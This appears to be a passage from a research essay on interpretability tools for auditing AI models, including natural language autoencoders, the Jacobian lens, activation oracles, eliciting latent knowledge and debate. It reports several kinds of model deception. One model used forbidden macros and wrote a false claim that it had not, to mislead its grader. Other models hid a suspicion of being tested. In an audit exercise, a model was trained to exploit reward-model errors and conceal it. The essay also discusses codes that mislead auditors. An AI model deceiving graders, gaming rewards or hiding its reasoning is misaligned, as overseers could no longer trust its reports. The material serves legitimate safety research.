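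*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) gives a more general reason for optimism. In essentially every case where a calculation or simulation has surprised mathematicians or physicists, they have eventually understood the result well enough to predict it. Christiano sees trained networks as more complicated than these cases but not different in kind. However, explaining a network's behaviour may be much harder than finding it. Mathematicians found and explained their surprising results by hand, whereas training finds far more complicated behaviours automatically. ARC hopes to find the explanations automatically too, but even if it succeeds, people may be unable to read them.

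Surprise accounting gives a reason to expect this. If training applied k bits of optimisation, we should not expect a complete explanation to contain much less than k bits of surprise. For the 432-parameter network, k is at most 13,824. If k were a tenth of that, a complete explanation would include about 1,400 yes-or-no facts about the weights, which a person could read in a day. A network with 7 billion parameters can hold 112 billion bits. If training had fixed only 1% of them, reading the facts at one per second would take about 35 years without a break, even if they were all in plain English. An explanation of a single behaviour could be much shorter.

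## Can another model translate, and who checks the translator?

If an explanation is too long or too strange for people to read, a language model might be able to read a network's activations for them and write a summary in English. Anthropic already uses such a tool to examine new models before release. The summaries have helped investigators, but many of their details are false, and the score researchers use to train the translator does not show which ones.

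### Models that write less down

Investigators often start with the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both found that this reasoning is becoming less informative in recent models.

Written reasoning can also leave out what matters most. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Nothing it wrote explained the line, but a translation of its activations described the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work.

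The same tool suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 often suspected it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the translations mentioned this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten, the model never wrote it down. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, the translations mentioned it in two, both conversations about designing tests.

### From activation to text and back

The tool is a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser reads an activation from one layer and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for a high value of

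share of variation rebuilt = 1 − (average squared error) ÷ (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

Always guessing the mean activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions lost 20 to 40% of the variation. The score does not show what was lost. If Z17 accounted for a thousandth of the variation, leaving it out of a description would lower the score by at most 0.001.

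The formula also doesn't require readable text, and some early runs produced garbled text while the score improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which guesses what a model reading a given passage would be thinking about. A penalty later discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from this starting point. This keeps the text readable, but the verbaliser starts from one model's guesses, in human concepts, about another model's thoughts.

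Some of the descriptions identify things that a model uses. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the results to the model's activation changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

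Each description takes about 500 tokens to write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so an auditor has to choose which tokens to describe.

### Words that a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for the part of a model's activity that it could readily put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

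1. Calculate how a very small change to an activation at one layer would change the last layer, both at that token and at later ones.
2. Average the result over many tokens in 1,000 texts. This gives one table of numbers, J, for the layer.
3. Multiply any activation h by J and score every token in the model's vocabulary:

scores = W × normalised(J × h),

where W is the table that the model itself uses to turn its last activation into scores for the next token. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

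The lens can show steps that a model does not write down. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out its working, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list at successively later layers. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the list, and replacing its direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these replacements produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

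The J-space consists of all the activations that can be made by adding together a few of these word directions, typically no more than 25. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in activations, but variation is a poor measure of importance. The researchers split the model's representations of various concepts into a J-space part, with only 6 to 7% of the variation, and the rest. They asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, and then replaced one of the two parts with the corresponding part for a different item. Swapping the J-space part moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. By the same reasoning, the 20 to 40% of variation that an NLA loses could include something important.

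A model can also use information without the J-space. When researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and asked for a famous author who wrote in the same language, it named Gabriel García Márquez. After they swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French", it named Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish despite the swap. If Z17 influences an agent in the way that Spanish influenced the continuation, the lens could miss it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model might also carry out well-practised misbehaviour without the J-space.

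Pierucci and colleagues suggest comparing the J-space with the rest of a model's activity as a concrete way to ask how much of that activity the model can put into words directly. However, the J-space does not measure H, the part that people can understand. For example, the language of a passage is an ordinary human concept even when a model handles it outside the J-space. Conversely, some lists from the lens make no sense to the researchers, who do not know whether the lists are noise or something they fail to recognise.

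### Asking an activation a question

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model that receives another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. Researchers train this oracle on questions with known answers, such as what hidden instructions the other model had. In one test, a model had learned to help users guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle revealed the word when the researchers asked.

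An activation oracle is convenient for an auditor with a specific question, but the question can prompt a false answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording questions could change their oracles' scores by 10%, and that the oracles sometimes invented answers with great confidence. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can also score well by inferring the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that text. Its answers would then describe the prompt rather than the model's thinking. An oracle does not reconstruct the activation, so there is no figure for how much of the activity its answers cover.

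### Fluent and false

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four NLAs Anthropic has released for open models. A judge split each description into separate claims and compared them with the text the model had been reading. The text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. One text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the text was about someone's real name, but it gave three wrong names.

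These percentages probably overstate the problem, because a claim can be true of the model without being in the text. For example, a correct report that Opus 4.6 was planning to write "rabbit" might have counted as unsupported. But wrong names are plainly errors. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, false claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in theirs.

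Despite the errors, a model that read only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that we should expect this, because reconstruction only requires enough information to tell one activation from another. A wrong name still indicates to the reconstructor that the text is about names.

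Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this by changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and rebuilding the activation. The change made a clear difference for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The test is not very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes NLAs that started from deliberately implausible descriptions. For example, a baking recipe was described as being about dogs. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reports that one of these NLAs rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal NLA, although a judge found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

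An auditor needs to distinguish a true account from a similar false one, so Denamganaï tested whether an NLA's description helps a judge do this. In each test, the judge read the description, then ranked one true account of a conversation and several false ones with one or two details changed. The judge's gain was the improvement over its score with a wrong description, as a percentage of the improvement needed for a perfect score. It gained 12% on one model and about 25% on another. When given the conversation itself, it gained 92 to 100%.

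However, auditors can easily read the conversation themselves, and they want translators for things that are not in it. Denamganaï therefore ran a model with and without a hint in the prompt to determine whether the hint had caused its answer. A simple probe could detect the hint's effect in the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and a judge who read them learned little about its effect.

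Other tests of this kind have also been discouraging. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), an agent reads a transcript, can consult an NLA, an Activation Oracle or a sparse autoencoder, and then predicts how changing the prompt would affect the model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that none of these tools improved on reading the transcript alone. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that rebuilding activations more accurately does not necessarily reproduce a model's behaviour more accurately.

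### A code that only the reconstructor understands

A description might also carry accurate information in words that mislead everyone except the reconstructor. Suppose the verbaliser writes "the agent will ask" whenever the activation indicates that the agent will not ask, and vice versa. If the reconstructor has learned the same convention, it rebuilds every activation just as well, but an auditor who reads the text believes the opposite of the truth. Denamganaï proved more generally that changing the convention and adjusting the reconstructor to match leaves every reconstruction score the same. A high reconstruction score therefore cannot show that a reader will understand the text correctly.

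Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order. But paraphrasing keeps the meaning of a description, so this test could miss a code in which "the agent will ask" stands for "the agent will not ask".

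A better test is to replace the reconstructor with one that was not trained on the verbaliser's output. Dingeto tried this on small models that read artificial stories whose facts were known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the original reconstructor came to depend on false statements. With an independent reconstructor, the share of those statements that affected the result fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements remained useful. Denamganaï made a similar swap with two of Anthropic's released NLAs and found signs of a private convention in one. Such a convention did not explain in either case why judges failed to pick out the true account.

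### Rewarding true claims

To make the verbaliser more accurate, Bazzani and Mossing used a judge to reward claims that the text confirmed and penalise those it contradicted. Accuracy improved substantially when they did this for the last 50 rounds of training, but the descriptions became vague and hedged when they did it throughout.

Every ability that Bazzani and Mossing measured improved during the first 100 rounds of training, but some then declined even though reconstruction continued to improve. For example, descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem. The researchers suggest that further training may replace details useful to an auditor with details more useful for rebuilding the activation.

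Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction reward to reward the verbaliser for narrowing down the possible activations. This slowed the growth of false claims without requiring a judge. Dingeto instead trained the model under study to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations, which let independent probes catch most false claims about those facts. Someone has to choose the facts in advance, so this would not help with Z17.

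### Looking for a planted goal

Researchers can test the translators on a model whose hidden goal they already know, as Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did in 2025. They had trained the model on documents about a made-up Oxford study, which described 52 errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal that it was doing so.

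Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it. We cannot attribute the difference to tools for looking inside the model, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise on another model with the same goal, using an AI agent as the auditor. The agent could find the goal without any training data when it had an NLA and could talk to the model. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. The agent typically got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions that mentioned known errors in reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. When the agent could search only the documents from the first stage of training, it often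 looked up "reward model" and found the fake study almost immediately. The NLA did not help in that case.

The Jacobian lens also detected the goal. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens at the start of the model's answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the goal. However, the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't know this might have overlooked them in a list with "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

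### What a planted answer can show

A planted goal gives auditors an answer to check against, and a comparison model shows how often a tool raises false alarms. But the success rate on planted goals may not carry over to problems that arise on their own, which could be at a different layer or take a different form. The NLA that found the goal read a layer just before the middle of the model, which the researchers chose because earlier work had located the relevant feature there. NLAs at a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual errors but not reward models. Auditors of an ordinary model would not have earlier work to guide their choice of layer.

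The verbaliser may also have drawn on its own weights. It started as a copy of the model with the planted goal, so the fake study had shaped those weights too. Lek and colleagues cite evidence that descriptions can reflect information already in the verbaliser. Such a description would still help someone searching for a hidden goal, but it would not show that the verbaliser had read the goal from the activations.

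More importantly for Z17, the planted goal came from documents in English, so people already had words for it. In a harder test, researchers would plant something that has no short description. For example, they could make an agent ask for confirmation whenever a small random network, like the one in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, gave a high output. A good translation would indicate that something unfamiliar was affecting the agent's decision, while a bad one would give a plausible reason, such as that the task looked risky.

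Some tests don't require researchers to plant anything in the model. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to guess the native language of people who had written essays in English. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. The activations seem to have contained knowledge that the model could not otherwise report. The test is less useful for stronger models, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the essays alone.

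### Eliciting latent knowledge

In the essay test, the researchers knew each writer's native language. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues described a harder problem, eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. Their example is again the diamond vault, where one model predicts what the cameras will show. A second model, the reporter, reads the first model's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases where they believe they know the answer.

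Two kinds of reporter could do well in training. A direct translator reports the information the first model contains. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe and reports that instead.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Answer people would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Still there | Still there | Still there |
| The cameras show a theft | Gone | Gone | Gone |
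| A thief fakes the camera pictures | Gone | Still there | Still there |

Training on the first two cases cannot distinguish the reporters. If the third case is in the training data, people will label it incorrectly, and training will favour the human simulator.

NLAs partly avoid this problem because their reconstruction score does not depend on what people believe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbaliser might report honestly on a dishonest model, since it is rewarded for conveying as much of the activation as possible. But the verbaliser begins by imitating guesses about what a model would think, and the reconstruction score does little to correct false claims that don't affect the reconstruction. Adding a judge brings the problem back, because the judge can only reward what it can confirm.

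Christiano and colleagues considered many solutions and looked for a case in which each would fail. For example, training could favour simple reporters, in the hope that translating is simpler than simulating a person, but translating might be more complicated if the first model's concepts are very different from ours. Training could also penalise inconsistent answers, but a person fooled by fake pictures can still have consistent beliefs.

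Another approach is to help people label fewer cases incorrectly. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose. If one model claimed that the diamond was safe, the other could point to the moment when the thief reached the camera cable, which the judge might have missed alone.

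Debate has its own weaknesses. A judge may prefer the more persuasive model. A dishonest model can also give a very long argument containing a mistake that its opponent may be unable to find, even if the opponent can identify the conclusion as false. If the disagreement is about an alien concept, the honest model may be unable to explain its side to a person.

The models could still debate Z17 by proposing interventions. If one claimed that raising Z17 always makes the agent ask for confirmation more often, the other could name a task on which the agent would ask less. The auditor could run that task and see which model was right without knowing what Z17 means. This would test claims about what Z17 does to the agent, but the judge would still have no way to assess claims about what Z17 represents.
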